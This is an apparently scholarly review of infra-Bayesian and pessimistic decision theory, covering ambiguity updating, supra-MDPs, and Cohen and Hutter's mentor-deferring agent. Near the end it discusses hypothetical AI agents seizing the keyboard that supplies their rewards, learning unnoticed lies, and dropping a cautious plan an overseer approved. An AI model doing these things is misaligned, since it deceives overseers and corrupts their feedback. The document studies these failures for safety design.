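Hypotheses under which a strange precaution would help are more of a problem. In one exchange with Appel, a reader imagined a hostile power that can do more harm the more energy is available, which would give the agent a reason to burn energy. Suppose that burning it leaves the agent 0.5 worse off in a normal world and 0.3 better off in the hostile one. The agent then burns the energy only if it weights the hostile hypothesis above 0.625. Appel answered that an agent with a sensible prior would act normally.

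This answers the charge that the theory makes every agent paranoid, but how fearful an agent is still depends on which uncertainties the designer expresses as weights and which as sets. Appel agreed that if the agent had no weights for the meteor and kept "meteor" and "no meteor" in one set, it could spend much of its time saying goodbye to people.

### Storing off-path value

When news arrives, the infra-Bayesian agent turns each model into a pair. The first part is whatever remains of the model's probabilities once the agent removes the branches that the news rules out. The agent does not scale these up to add to 1. The second part is a constant, the off-path value, which is what the agent's plan would have earned on the removed branches. If the plan is $g$ and the news is $E$, a way of continuing $f$ scores

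$$\min_{p\in C}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_{s\in E}p(s)\,u(f(s))}_{\text{what can still happen}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s\notin E}p(s)\,u(g(s))}_{\text{off-path value}}\Big].$$

In the urn problem where yellow pays 1, the model with probability $\lambda$ of black keeps a weight of $1/3$ on red and $\lambda$ on black after the observation "not yellow". Its constant is $2/3-\lambda$.

| Bet after "not yellow" | What can still happen | Off-path value | Total | Worst case |
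|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $\lambda$ | $2/3-\lambda$ | $2/3$ | $2/3$ |
| Red | $1/3$ | $2/3-\lambda$ | $1-\lambda$ | $1/3$ |
| Coin toss | $1/6+\lambda/2$ | $2/3-\lambda$ | $5/6-\lambda/2$ | $1/2$ |

These are the values the bets had in advance, so the agent bets on black as planned. An urn with no black balls is no longer especially bad for that bet, because the agent still counts the 60 yellow balls such an urn would contain.

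Leaving the probabilities unscaled also means that a model that gave the news a low probability has little effect on the choice. Siniscalchi's agent, which bet against a reliable signal, would now keep to a plan to follow the signal, because naming the state it indicates scores 0.98 and naming the other scores 0.01.

The constant depends on the agent's own plan as well as on the world. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has two models:

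- In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it earns $1/2$ if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The coin has landed heads. The best answer now depends on what the agent would have said if it had landed tails.

| Answer after heads | Would have said "tails" after tails | Would have said "heads" after tails |
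|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | $1/4$ | $1/4$ |
| "Tails" | $1/2$ | $0$ |

An agent that would have answered correctly after tails gets $1/2$ from that branch under the first model and $1/4$ under the second, so it should protect itself against the second by saying "tails". An agent that would have answered wrongly gets nothing from that branch under the first model and should say "heads". Prior-by-prior updating scores both answers at 0, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

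### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Appel and Kosoy state the main result in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*. It applies to any plan, any history the plan might reach, and any other way of continuing from that history. If the updated agent prefers one of the two continuations, it also preferred that one before updating, given the same behaviour everywhere else. The same holds for indifference.

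The reason is a formula that links the two sets of scores. After updating, the agent shifts and rescales its scores so that getting the worst possible outcome for certain is worth 0 and getting the best is worth 1. Write $V_E$ for the rescaled scores and, as before, $f_Eg$ for the plan that follows $f$ if $E$ happens and $g$ if it does not. Then

$$V(f_Eg)=V(0_Eg)+P_g(E)\,V_E(f),\qquad P_g(E)=V(1_Eg)-V(0_Eg),$$

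where 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best outcomes. The first term and the factor $P_g(E)$ are the same for every $f$. As long as the factor is positive, the plan with the higher score after the news also had the higher score before it. The factor is zero only if, in the worst case, nothing that happens after $E$ can make any difference to the agent, and then the update is undefined.

$P_g(E)$ is the probability of $E$ when there is a single model, but with several models it is closer to a measure of how much is at stake. For the same urn, $P_g(\text{not yellow})$ is 1 if yellow pays 1 and $1/3$ if yellow pays nothing.

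This guarantee is stronger than Hanany and Klibanoff's, whose agent became indifferent between black and the coin toss. The infra-Bayesian agent still strictly prefers black. Updating on two pieces of news one after the other also gives the same result as updating on both together, so the order in which they arrive makes no difference.

The infra-Bayesian agent also stays cautious about options outside its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has kept only models with at least 45 black balls, so it would pay 0.59 for an extra ticket on black. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses if it has kept all its pairs. With the ticket, its worst case would be an urn with no black balls, where it would lose 0.59 a third of the time, and its score would fall from $2/3$ to 0.47.

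In return, the agent has to know its utility function and what it would have done on every branch that the news ruled out. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* treats the second requirement as a theoretical ideal that real agents do not meet.

### Why a set of models does not stay one

An agent that starts with an ordinary set of models usually needs the pairs from its first update onwards. Suppose yellow pays $1/2$, and consider sure payments after "not yellow". A payment of 0 scores 0, a payment of $1/2$ scores $1/2$, and a payment of 1 scores $2/3$. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 0, $3/4$ and 1. Under any probability distribution, a sure payment of $1/2$ scores halfway between payments of 0 and 1, so no set of distributions can produce these scores.

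The scores bend because the worst urn depends on how much the agent is about to receive. The worst urn is the one with no yellow balls if the agent is about to receive less than yellow would have paid, and the one with the most yellow balls if it is about to receive more. Appel and Kosoy therefore build their theory on sets of pairs, and treat ordinary sets of models as a special case. They call a set of pairs an infradistribution if it meets certain conditions.

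### The rule's earlier history

Kosoy has said that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained the correct updating rule, though without the pairs. This is true of the paper's general definition, which covers a family of rules. The modeller picks a rule by choosing a plan $h$ for the case where $E$ does not happen. After $E$, the agent prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when it preferred $f_Eh$ to $g_Eh$ in advance. If $h$ is the agent's own plan, the result is the infra-Bayesian update.

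But Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper is better known for a different member of the family, in which $h$ pays the best possible prize. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* credits them with an axiomatic basis for the Dempster–Shafer rule, an older method for updating imprecise beliefs. They showed that the Dempster–Shafer rule coincides with maximum-likelihood updating for agents that both theories can describe.

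In the urn example, the two updates agree if yellow pays 1. That is the best prize in the problem, so the agent's own plan and the best possible prize give the same $h$. If yellow pays nothing, only the infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent to its plan of betting on red, scoring red at 1 and black at 0.

### Supra-MDPs

Gelb's series of posts *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* models problems with many steps as supra-MDPs, which are robust Markov decision processes with sa-rectangular sets. The prefix "supra" comes from "supremum", because the agent minimises losses instead of maximising rewards and its worst case is therefore the highest expected loss.

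In Gelb's example, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. If it does, the population has a 6 per cent chance of dying out that year. If it does not, the chance is between 8 and 20 per cent, depending on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure and changes over time. In the worst case, the tigers survive ten years with probability $0.94^{10}\approx0.54$ if the group protects them every year, and $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$ if it never does.

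Nature may pick a different distribution each year, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The true environment therefore need not be a Markov decision process, as long as its distributions stay within the sets. Because Nature chooses at every step after seeing the agent's action, the agent can use a robust Bellman equation.

The agent has a best policy that is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, if the agent can see that state, there are finitely many states and actions, and it discounts by the same factor each period. If we change any best policy so that, from some period on, the agent does whatever is best for its current state, its worst-case loss cannot rise, because Nature's later options do not depend on how the agent reached that state. If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, the policy must also depend on how many steps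 are left.

In a supra-MDP, the off-path value doesn't affect what the agent does, because the set of models is already rectangular. It matters when something hidden stays fixed, like the contents of the urn. Gelb represents such problems as supra-POMDPs, in which the agent sees observations but not the state. Any hypothesis that is a set of possible environments can be represented this way if the hidden state includes the true environment and the history so far. But the agent then can't rely on a policy that depends only on its current observation.

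A designer can also use supra-MDPs to simplify a large problem by merging several states into one and giving the merged state every transition that any of its members might have. The agent can guarantee in the original problem anything it can guarantee in the smaller one.

An agent that doesn't know the sets in advance has to learn them. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best worst-case value. For problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, Tian and colleagues found an efficient method whose total regret over $E$ episodes grows roughly as $E^{2/3}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy improved the rate to $\sqrt E$, but Gelb lists finding an efficient method with this rate as an open problem.

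### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with no changing state, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, or "arms". To save memory, it stores only the pairs that can affect the worst case. As a check, they gave it a single pair containing the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically in four test problems.

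In the next experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change in any way at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

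They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or add an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha)+1$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy they tried. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested whether it could evaluate whole policies, not whether it could learn or guard against a worst case.

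The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is which, but not over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both.

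| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesians in the table always choose the arm that currently looks best. Thompson sampling explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. It hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5 per cent of runs.

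The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull would then add 9.6 to the regret on average, so in a typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm only once. In a safe world it gave up 0.4 in reward on 99 of the 100 pulls. It could not discover this mistake, because the arm it settled on gives the same reward in both kinds of world.

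At these odds, a Bayesian that knows which arm pays more will avoid that arm if it gives risky worlds a weight above 4 per cent, because the arm is then worth less than 0.3. The Bayesian that did badly gave them a weight of 1 per cent when the true figure was 99. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent can do without a good prior about the trap, but a Bayesian with a fairly poor prior would also have avoided it.

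None of these experiments tests whether the update prevents reversals. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesians, not with a worst-case planner that updates prior by prior, and left problems with several connected steps to future work. In the setting with changing probabilities, the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### When an earlier self should bind a later one

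The infra-Bayesian agent is not consequentialist. It bets on black because of a payment for yellow that it can no longer receive, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections to resolute choice also apply to it. Appel and Kosoy accept this and regard some of the resulting behaviour as a merit of the theory.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent to pay 1. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12\times10-\tfrac12\times1=4.5$ in advance, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, even an agent with one model will refuse if it considers only what can still happen. The earlier proof that such agents keep their plans does not cover this case,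 because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent does after tails. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the 5 that its policy earns on average from heads.

One reader asked Kosoy why the earlier self should be right and the later one wrong. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since a prior is subjective and nothing forces a later self to respect it. But it is still worth knowing what an agent would do if its earlier self could enforce its opinions. Designers of learning algorithms have a further reason to care, because regret guarantees are defined relative to the agent's initial beliefs, and an agent that departs from those beliefs may lose the guarantee.

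This reason is convincing for a designer who will judge the agent by how well it does overall, but less so if the agent's state is supposed to record what it has learned. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that the proportion of black to yellow is unknown and the hypothesis that there are 30 balls of each colour. The infra-Bayesian version of Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by that hypothesis's $P_g(E)$. After "not yellow", the weight of the first hypothesis rises to $3/5$ if yellow would have paid 1 and falls to $1/3$ if yellow would have paid nothing, although the news and the urn are the same in both cases. Siniscalchi's complaint about beliefs that depend on lost payments therefore applies to these weights, even though the agent has not discarded any models. Appel and Kosoy would say that the weights reflect what is at stake and are not probabilities in the usual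 sense.

Kosoy does not think that an agent's later self should always defer to its earlier self. The earlier self may have good reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance if the later self has had time to run more calculations. The agent's opinions about the outside world can then change in ways that the usual rule would not produce, unless the agent treats the results of its calculations as observations. In either case, the agent should not be able to predict which way its opinion will move, because if it could, it would already have changed its mind.

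A practical agent may also not need full consistency. Kosoy suspects that in problems where the agent can always get from any state to any other, it would lose little by using an updating rule that discards everything except the current state.

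## Pessimistic agents that rebuild their set of models as they learn

The agents described so far start with a set of models and update it as they receive new information. Systems that learn from data often use a simpler method, in which they keep a best estimate with a margin of error around it and plan for the worst case inside that margin. When more data arrive, they revise the estimate and draw a new margin. The models inside the new margin may differ from those that updating the old set would have produced, which gives the agent a second reason to abandon its plans.

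### One signal and two sets

Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, gives an example. The state is either high or low. The agent's best estimate is that the two are equally likely, but it considers any probability of the high state from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. A risky option pays 1 if the state is high and $-1$ if it is low, and a safe option always pays 0.3. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time.

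Suppose the signal is "high". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of high by 4 under every model, so the best estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the range becomes

$$\left[\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7},\ \frac{0.8\times0.7}{0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3}\right]\approx[0.63,\ 0.90].$$

In the worst case the risky option is then worth about 0.26, so the agent chooses the safe option. If the agent instead rebuilds its set with a margin of 0.1 around its new estimate, the set is $[0.7, 0.9]$. The risky option is then worth 0.4 in the worst case, so the agent takes the risk.

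Under the old set, the safe option is also better in advance. Playing safe after either signal is worth 0.3. If the agent takes the risk after "high" and plays safe after "low", its expected payoff is $0.04+0.82p$, where $p$ is the initial probability of high, and this payoff can be as low as 0.286. The agent would therefore have kept its plan if it had updated its old set instead of rebuilding it, so the rebuilding alone causes the reversal. Nor is rebuilding a statistical mistake, since statisticians normally narrow their margins as data accumulate.

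Making the original set rectangular does not make the agent consistent, because a rectangular set ensures consistency only while the agent keeps using it. The rectangular hull lets the probability of hearing "high" vary from 0.38 to 0.62 independently of what the signal means, but after "high" the risky option is still worth 0.26 under the hull and 0.4 under the rebuilt set. Yanç proves that plans and later choices agree for all possible payoffs only if each set is in effect rectangular and each rebuilt set values options exactly as the old set would after updating.

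### Ambiguity, compatibility and convergence

A rebuilding rule is called compatible if it always agrees with prior-by-prior updating. The requirements for such a rule are easier to see in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the original range runs from about $-0.85$ to $0.85$. The signal adds $\ln4\approx1.39$ to every model, so the updated range runs from 0.54 to 2.23 and has the same width. The rebuilt range, from 0.85 to 2.20, is narrower.

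Updating therefore shifts a set along this scale without changing its size or shape, and something similar holds with more than two states. A rule that rebuilds the set after every piece of evidence agrees with updating only if the set keeps the same size and shape each time. But an agent that wants its whole set to converge on one model has to keep making the set smaller.

Yanç turns this into an impossibility result. A rule cannot keep some real ambiguity, be compatible with updating, and also make the whole set converge on the truth. If it does the last two, the set must have contained only one model all along. The result needs four conditions:

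- The set is closed and bounded on the log-odds scale, and changes continuously with the best estimate.
- The agent can receive arbitrarily weak evidence, which barely moves the estimate. Otherwise the rule could use a different shape at each date.
- The possible kinds of evidence are varied enough that, in combination, they could move the estimate from any point to almost any other.
- The model on which the set converges gives every state a positive probability.

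The example with the 80 per cent signal does not meet the second and third conditions, because each signal multiplies or divides the odds by exactly 4. Measurements with continuous noise are more likely to meet them.

The fourth condition limits the result considerably. If "high" signals outnumber "low" ones by five, the updated range is about 0.9977 to 0.9996. That range is as wide as before in log-odds, but its width is negligible for most practical purposes. So an agent that updates every model can still learn which state is true. The impossibility arises when the set has to narrow to a point while some uncertainty about the state remains.

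To fix this, Yanç proposes choosing one shape and keeping it, such as an average of the shapes the statistical method would have produced at different dates. Rebuilding then causes no reversals, but at some dates the margins will be wider than the statistical method would make them, and at others narrower.

### The Price of Relearning

The loss from rebuilding depends on the set of models used to measure it, and Yanç uses the original set. The Price of Relearning is the worst-case value of the best plan the agent could have committed to, minus the value of what a sophisticated agent actually does, both under the original set. In the example, once the signal has arrived, it is $0.30-0.26$, or about 0.04.

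The price measures how far the agent departs from the standard that justified its plan. A positive price does not show that the agent chose badly. If the true probability of high after the signal is 0.8, the risky option earns 0.6 on average, twice as much as the safe one. Yanç does not claim that the original set is better informed than later ones.

The loss from rebuilding the set of models is often zero. If the best action under the original set beats the next best by more than twice the largest disagreement between the original and rebuilt sets about any action's value, the later agent picks the same action. When the agent can adjust its action smoothly, as a shop can adjust a price, a small disagreement shifts the action slightly, and the loss is at most proportional to the square of the disagreement.

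Rebuilding can also make an agent more pessimistic. Yanç considers a seller who does not know how strongly demand falls as the price rises. The seller models this unknown with a normal distribution whose mean may lie within a fixed number of standard deviations of the best estimate. Suppose new data cut the variance to a quarter. Updating then shrinks the range of candidate means to a quarter of its original width. The standard deviation only halves, so a rebuilt range is half as wide as the original and twice as wide as the updated one.

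With the wider margin, the seller fears steeper demand and charges less. A lower price reveals less about how price affects demand, so the seller stays uncertain for longer and keeps charging less. Using sales records for orange juice from 83 shops, Yanç finds that rebuilt margins would typically be 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as updated ones, and that prices would be roughly 10 to 16 per cent lower as a result. These figures come from applying the model to old data, and no shop has tried the two methods side by side.

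### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an AI agent that rebuilds its set of models at every step. They wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers could not describe in advance. The agent is an idealisation, since in general no computer could carry out its calculations.

The agent has a countable list of world-models, which must contain the true world-model $\mu$. A world-model $\nu$ gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's next action. Unlike most work on robust Markov decision processes, the theory does not assume that the world has a finite number of states or that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under $\nu$ after history $h$, scaled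 to the same range.

At every step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weight of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the heaviest models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. These form its set, $\mathcal M_t$. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent is "95% pessimistic".
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case over that set, whose value is
$$Y_t=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V_\nu^\pi(h).$$
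4. It decides whether to hand the choice to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. To do so, it draws a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy at random from its current beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn, $X_t$. If $X_t$ exceeds $Y_t$ plus a random positive amount $Z_t$, or if $Y_t$ is 0, the mentor acts.
5. Otherwise, the agent takes the first action of its own policy. At the next step it starts again.

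This agent is naive in the sense used earlier. Step 3 scores a whole policy as if the agent would carry it out and keep the same set of models, but it may do neither. The fixed discount factor rules out the reversals caused by changing impatience, which Lattimore and Hutter have studied. The agent can still reverse its plans because it takes a minimum, as the planner with the urn does, and because models enter and leave its set.

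### When a model enters or leaves the set

Cohen and Hutter do not discuss such reversals, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. The agent has three models with weights 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and $\beta=0.9$. It will hear whether an alarm sounds, then choose a bold or a cautious act.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | $0.60$ | $0.35$ | $0.05$ |
| Probability of the alarm | $0.05$ | $0.05$ | $0.50$ |
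| Weight after the alarm | $0.41$ | $0.24$ | $0.34$ |
| Value of the bold act | $0.8$ | $0.8$ | $0$ |
| Value of the cautious act | $0.5$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |

At first, models 1 and 2 cover 95 per cent of the weight, so the set leaves out model 3. The agent plans to act boldly whether or not the alarm sounds. If it sounds, the two heaviest models are 1 and 3, which cover only 76 per cent. The set must then include all three models, and the agent rejects the bold act because it could turn out too badly under model 3.

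The agent knew that the alarm might sound and had planned to go ahead regardless. If it had simply updated its first set of models, it would still go ahead. An agent that averaged over all three models would also go ahead, since it would value the bold act at about 0.52. The pessimistic agent's caution may be sensible, but it comes late, perhaps after the agent has spent resources preparing for the bold act.

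A reversal can also go from caution to boldness. Let $\beta$ be 0.96. The set now contains all three models from the start, and the agent plans to be cautious whether or not the alarm sounds. If the alarm stays silent, the weight of model 3 falls to 0.03. The other two models together have weight 0.97, which is more than $\beta$, so model 3 drops out of the set. The agent then acts boldly, which an overseer who had approved the cautious plan would not expect.

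In the urn problem, dropping a model can let the agent follow its original plan. Suppose $\beta=0.8$ and the agent gives weights of $1/4$, $1/2$ and $1/4$ to urns with 0, 30 and 60 black balls. Its set contains all three urns, so if yellow pays 1 it plans to bet on black. After the agent learns "not yellow", the weights become $1/8$, $1/2$ and $3/8$. The last two urns have a combined weight of $7/8$, which exceeds $\beta$, so the agent drops the urn without black balls. In the worst case, a bet on black is now worth $1/2$ and a bet on red $1/3$, so the agent bets on black as planned.

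But if yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and then switches to black. With $\beta=0.9$ the agent rules out no urns, and it breaks its plan when yellow pays 1 rather than when yellow pays nothing. The share $\beta$ has much the same effect here as the threshold in partial Bayesian updating.

### Avoiding what has never happened before

The agent's main safety guarantee concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be an event that happens when someone takes a certain kind of action, such as pressing a particular button. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause $E$. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens. The probability of this is at least

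$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the true world-model's prior weight and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. The proof compares the true world-model with a doomed twin, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the twin's prior weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Until $E$ happens, the truth and its twin predict the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$.
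2. The weight of the true model is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to $1/c$ of its prior value or lower is at most $1/c$.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin's weight will therefore probably stay above $1-\beta$. The other models together then weigh less than $\beta$, so the agent has to include the twin in its set.
4. While the twin is in the set, any policy that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If another policy has a positive value, the agent prefers it. If none does, $Y_t$ is 0 and the mentor acts.

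For example, if the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, $\beta=0.99999$ gives a probability of at least 99 per cent, while $\beta=0.999$ guarantees nothing.

The designers do not have to describe $E$, but their list of world-models must be rich enough to include the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that runs within some limit on time and memory. A program must also be able to check for $E$ within a similar limit. But since $c_E$ depends on $E$, designers who cannot describe a disaster will find it hard to tell how large $\beta$ has to be. If the disaster unfolds slowly, the event to avoid is "taking an action that makes the disaster likely", which may take far more computation to check than the disaster itself.

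Each step of the proof uses only the agent's current set of models and the first action of its current policy. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent has abandoned an earlier plan or will not carry out the rest of its current one.

The guarantee may depend on them, as another invented example shows. A signal appears with probability 1/2 under each of the three models in the agent's set. If it appears, the agent can either cause $E$ or choose a safe act.

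| | Truth | Doomed twin | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| Signal, and the agent causes $E$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| Signal, and the agent acts safely | $0.2$ | $0.2$ | $0.2$ |
| Advance value of planning to cause $E$ | $1$ | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| Advance value of planning the safe act | $0.6$ | $0.6$ | $0.1$ |

In advance, the plan to cause $E$ is worth 0.5 in the worst case and the safe plan only 0.1, because the twin gives less reward after the signal but makes up for it when there is no signal. Once the signal appears, causing $E$ is worth 0 and acting safely is worth 0.2, so Cohen and Hutter's agent drops its plan and acts safely. A resolute agent would cause $E$. So would an infra-Bayesian agent with the same set of models, because it would still count the reward the twin would have given without the signal.

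### Doing as well as the mentor

A second theorem is meant to show that pessimism need not make the agent useless. According to Cohen and Hutter, the value of the agent's own policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0. The agent can also improve on the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns $1/2$. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

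The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy remained noticeably better than the agent's, the agent would keep asking for help and would collect data on what happens when the mentor acts for any number $k$ of steps. Its top models would learn to predict these steps correctly, so if the mentor's advantage showed up within them, the agent would adopt the mentor's behaviour. The advantage would therefore have to lie more than $k$ steps ahead for every $k$, but discounting makes such distant rewards negligible.

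The argument relies on the result that, as data accumulate, the world-models in the agent's set all come to agree with the truth about what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does. Models that keep predicting badly lose weight and eventually drop out of the set.

This suggests that reversals should become rarer along the path the agent follows, although Cohen and Hutter do not draw that conclusion. When every model in the set makes the same predictions about two plans, it makes no difference which model Nature picks, and the agent behaves as if it had a single model. But the models may still disagree about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes, and reversals over those actions can continue forever.

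In fact, they can prevent the agent from reaching the mentor's level. Suppose a lamp is on or off in each period, with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a cautious act with a reward of 0.3 or a bold one. Under one model, the bold act's reward is 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. The other model swaps these two rewards. The models have equal weight and $\beta$ is 0.9, so both are in the set. The discount factor is also 0.9. Trying the bold act once reveals which model is true. The agent can then choose the bold act only when its reward is 0.9 and the cautious act otherwise, for an average reward of 0.6 per period.

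The agent sees the lamp and compares two policies. If it is bold now, it may earn only 0.1 in this period before earning 0.6 on average. If it waits and is bold in the next period, whatever the lamp shows, it earns 0.3 now, 0.5 on average in the next period, and 0.6 after that. The worst-case values are

$$\underbrace{0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.6}_{\text{bold now}}=0.550,\qquad \underbrace{0.1\times0.3+0.09\times0.5+0.81\times0.6}_{\text{bold next period}}=0.561.$$

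So the agent waits. In the next period it sees the lamp again, makes the same calculation and waits again. It always plans to be bold next time, and earns 0.3 in every period.

A mentor who is always bold would earn 0.5 on average, but the agent never asks for help because it values its own plan at 0.561 and the mentor's policy at no more than 0.54. Both models correctly predict everything the agent sees, so the merging of models does not help either.

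The example contradicts the theorem as stated and shows where the proof needs another assumption. At one step, Cohen and Hutter treat the policy the agent follows over time as the one that maximises its current worst-case value. The two policies are the same only if the agent carries out its plans. The proof of the safety theorem does not have this gap, because it uses only the first action.

The paper's appendix also gives an algorithm that approximates the agent but behaves differently in this example. The algorithm takes a new minimum at every step it looks ahead, much as if Nature could choose again each time. An agent using it therefore expects to learn nothing from a bold act and values its best policy at only 0.3. If $Z_t$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, this agent asks the mentor roughly one time in ten, and the mentor's first bold act reveals the true model. The more pessimistic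 calculation leads to the better result here because the agent does not rely on a plan it will abandon.

### Tampering and imitation

Cohen and Hutter end with an informal discussion of why anyone might want such an agent. They cover imitation and agents that tamper with their own rewards, but do not mention abandoned plans.

Suppose a human operator types in the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the agent will get whatever number someone types. Another predicts that the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is. Both fit the data as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the keyboard, but under the first, the best policy is to seize it. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try this to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would value seizing the keyboard at no more than the reward the second model predicts, so it would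 probably leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this example as motivation and do not claim to have settled the question.

An agent that only imitated the mentor would also be fairly safe. The pessimistic agent's designers expect it to do better because people often miss patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent would act on these. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) applies similar principles to an agent that does imitate. If an event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts.

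### Can an agent be pessimistic enough and still act?

A common objection is that an agent with a safe value of $\beta$ might do little except defer to its mentor. The safety proof relies on the set containing doomed twins, world-models that predict zero reward forever if the agent causes a catastrophe. But harmless events also have doomed twins, such as a model that predicts zero reward forever if the agent sends an email on a Tuesday. If the catastrophe model and the email model are equally simple and start with similar weights, a $\beta$ that keeps the catastrophe model in the set will probably keep the email model too.

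The mentor can remove such fears one at a time, for example by sending an email on a Tuesday and earning a normal reward. But with $\beta=0.99999$, the set could contain tens of thousands of twins. Cohen and Hutter claim that requests for help eventually stop, without giving a limit on how long this takes. An agent that has learned to trust only what its mentor has already done may also be of little use beyond imitation.

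In a later essay, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes a version that engineers might be able to train. The agent acts in the world and collects data. A second system, the adversary, uses the data to learn a world-model that makes the agent's predicted rewards as low as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. It becomes more pessimistic as the adversary is allowed to fit the data less closely.

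Cohen argues that such an agent would not lie. Designers can supply training data in which lying always leads to the lowest reward. People will have caught all the lies in these data, so the most likely world-model may be one in which only the lies people notice are punished. But a model in which every lie is punished also fits the data, and the adversary has a reason to choose it. The agent can try out new and subtle lies inside this model and learn that they are all punished. The same reasoning applies to tampering with feedback.

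This argument holds only if the adversary finds the relevant model. If training gets stuck on a model that punishes only noticed lies, the agent has no reason to avoid unnoticed ones. The proof for the idealised agent does not have this problem because that agent considers every model on its list.

The essay accepts that an adversary with too much leeway could find a plausible disaster for every action, leaving the agent unable to act. More training data would rule out some of these scenarios. Designers could also restrict pessimism to particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, or look for ways to make unwanted models more complex and so harder for the adversary to use. Cohen adds that if pessimism did hamper the agent too much, the agent would fail gracefully rather than catastrophically.

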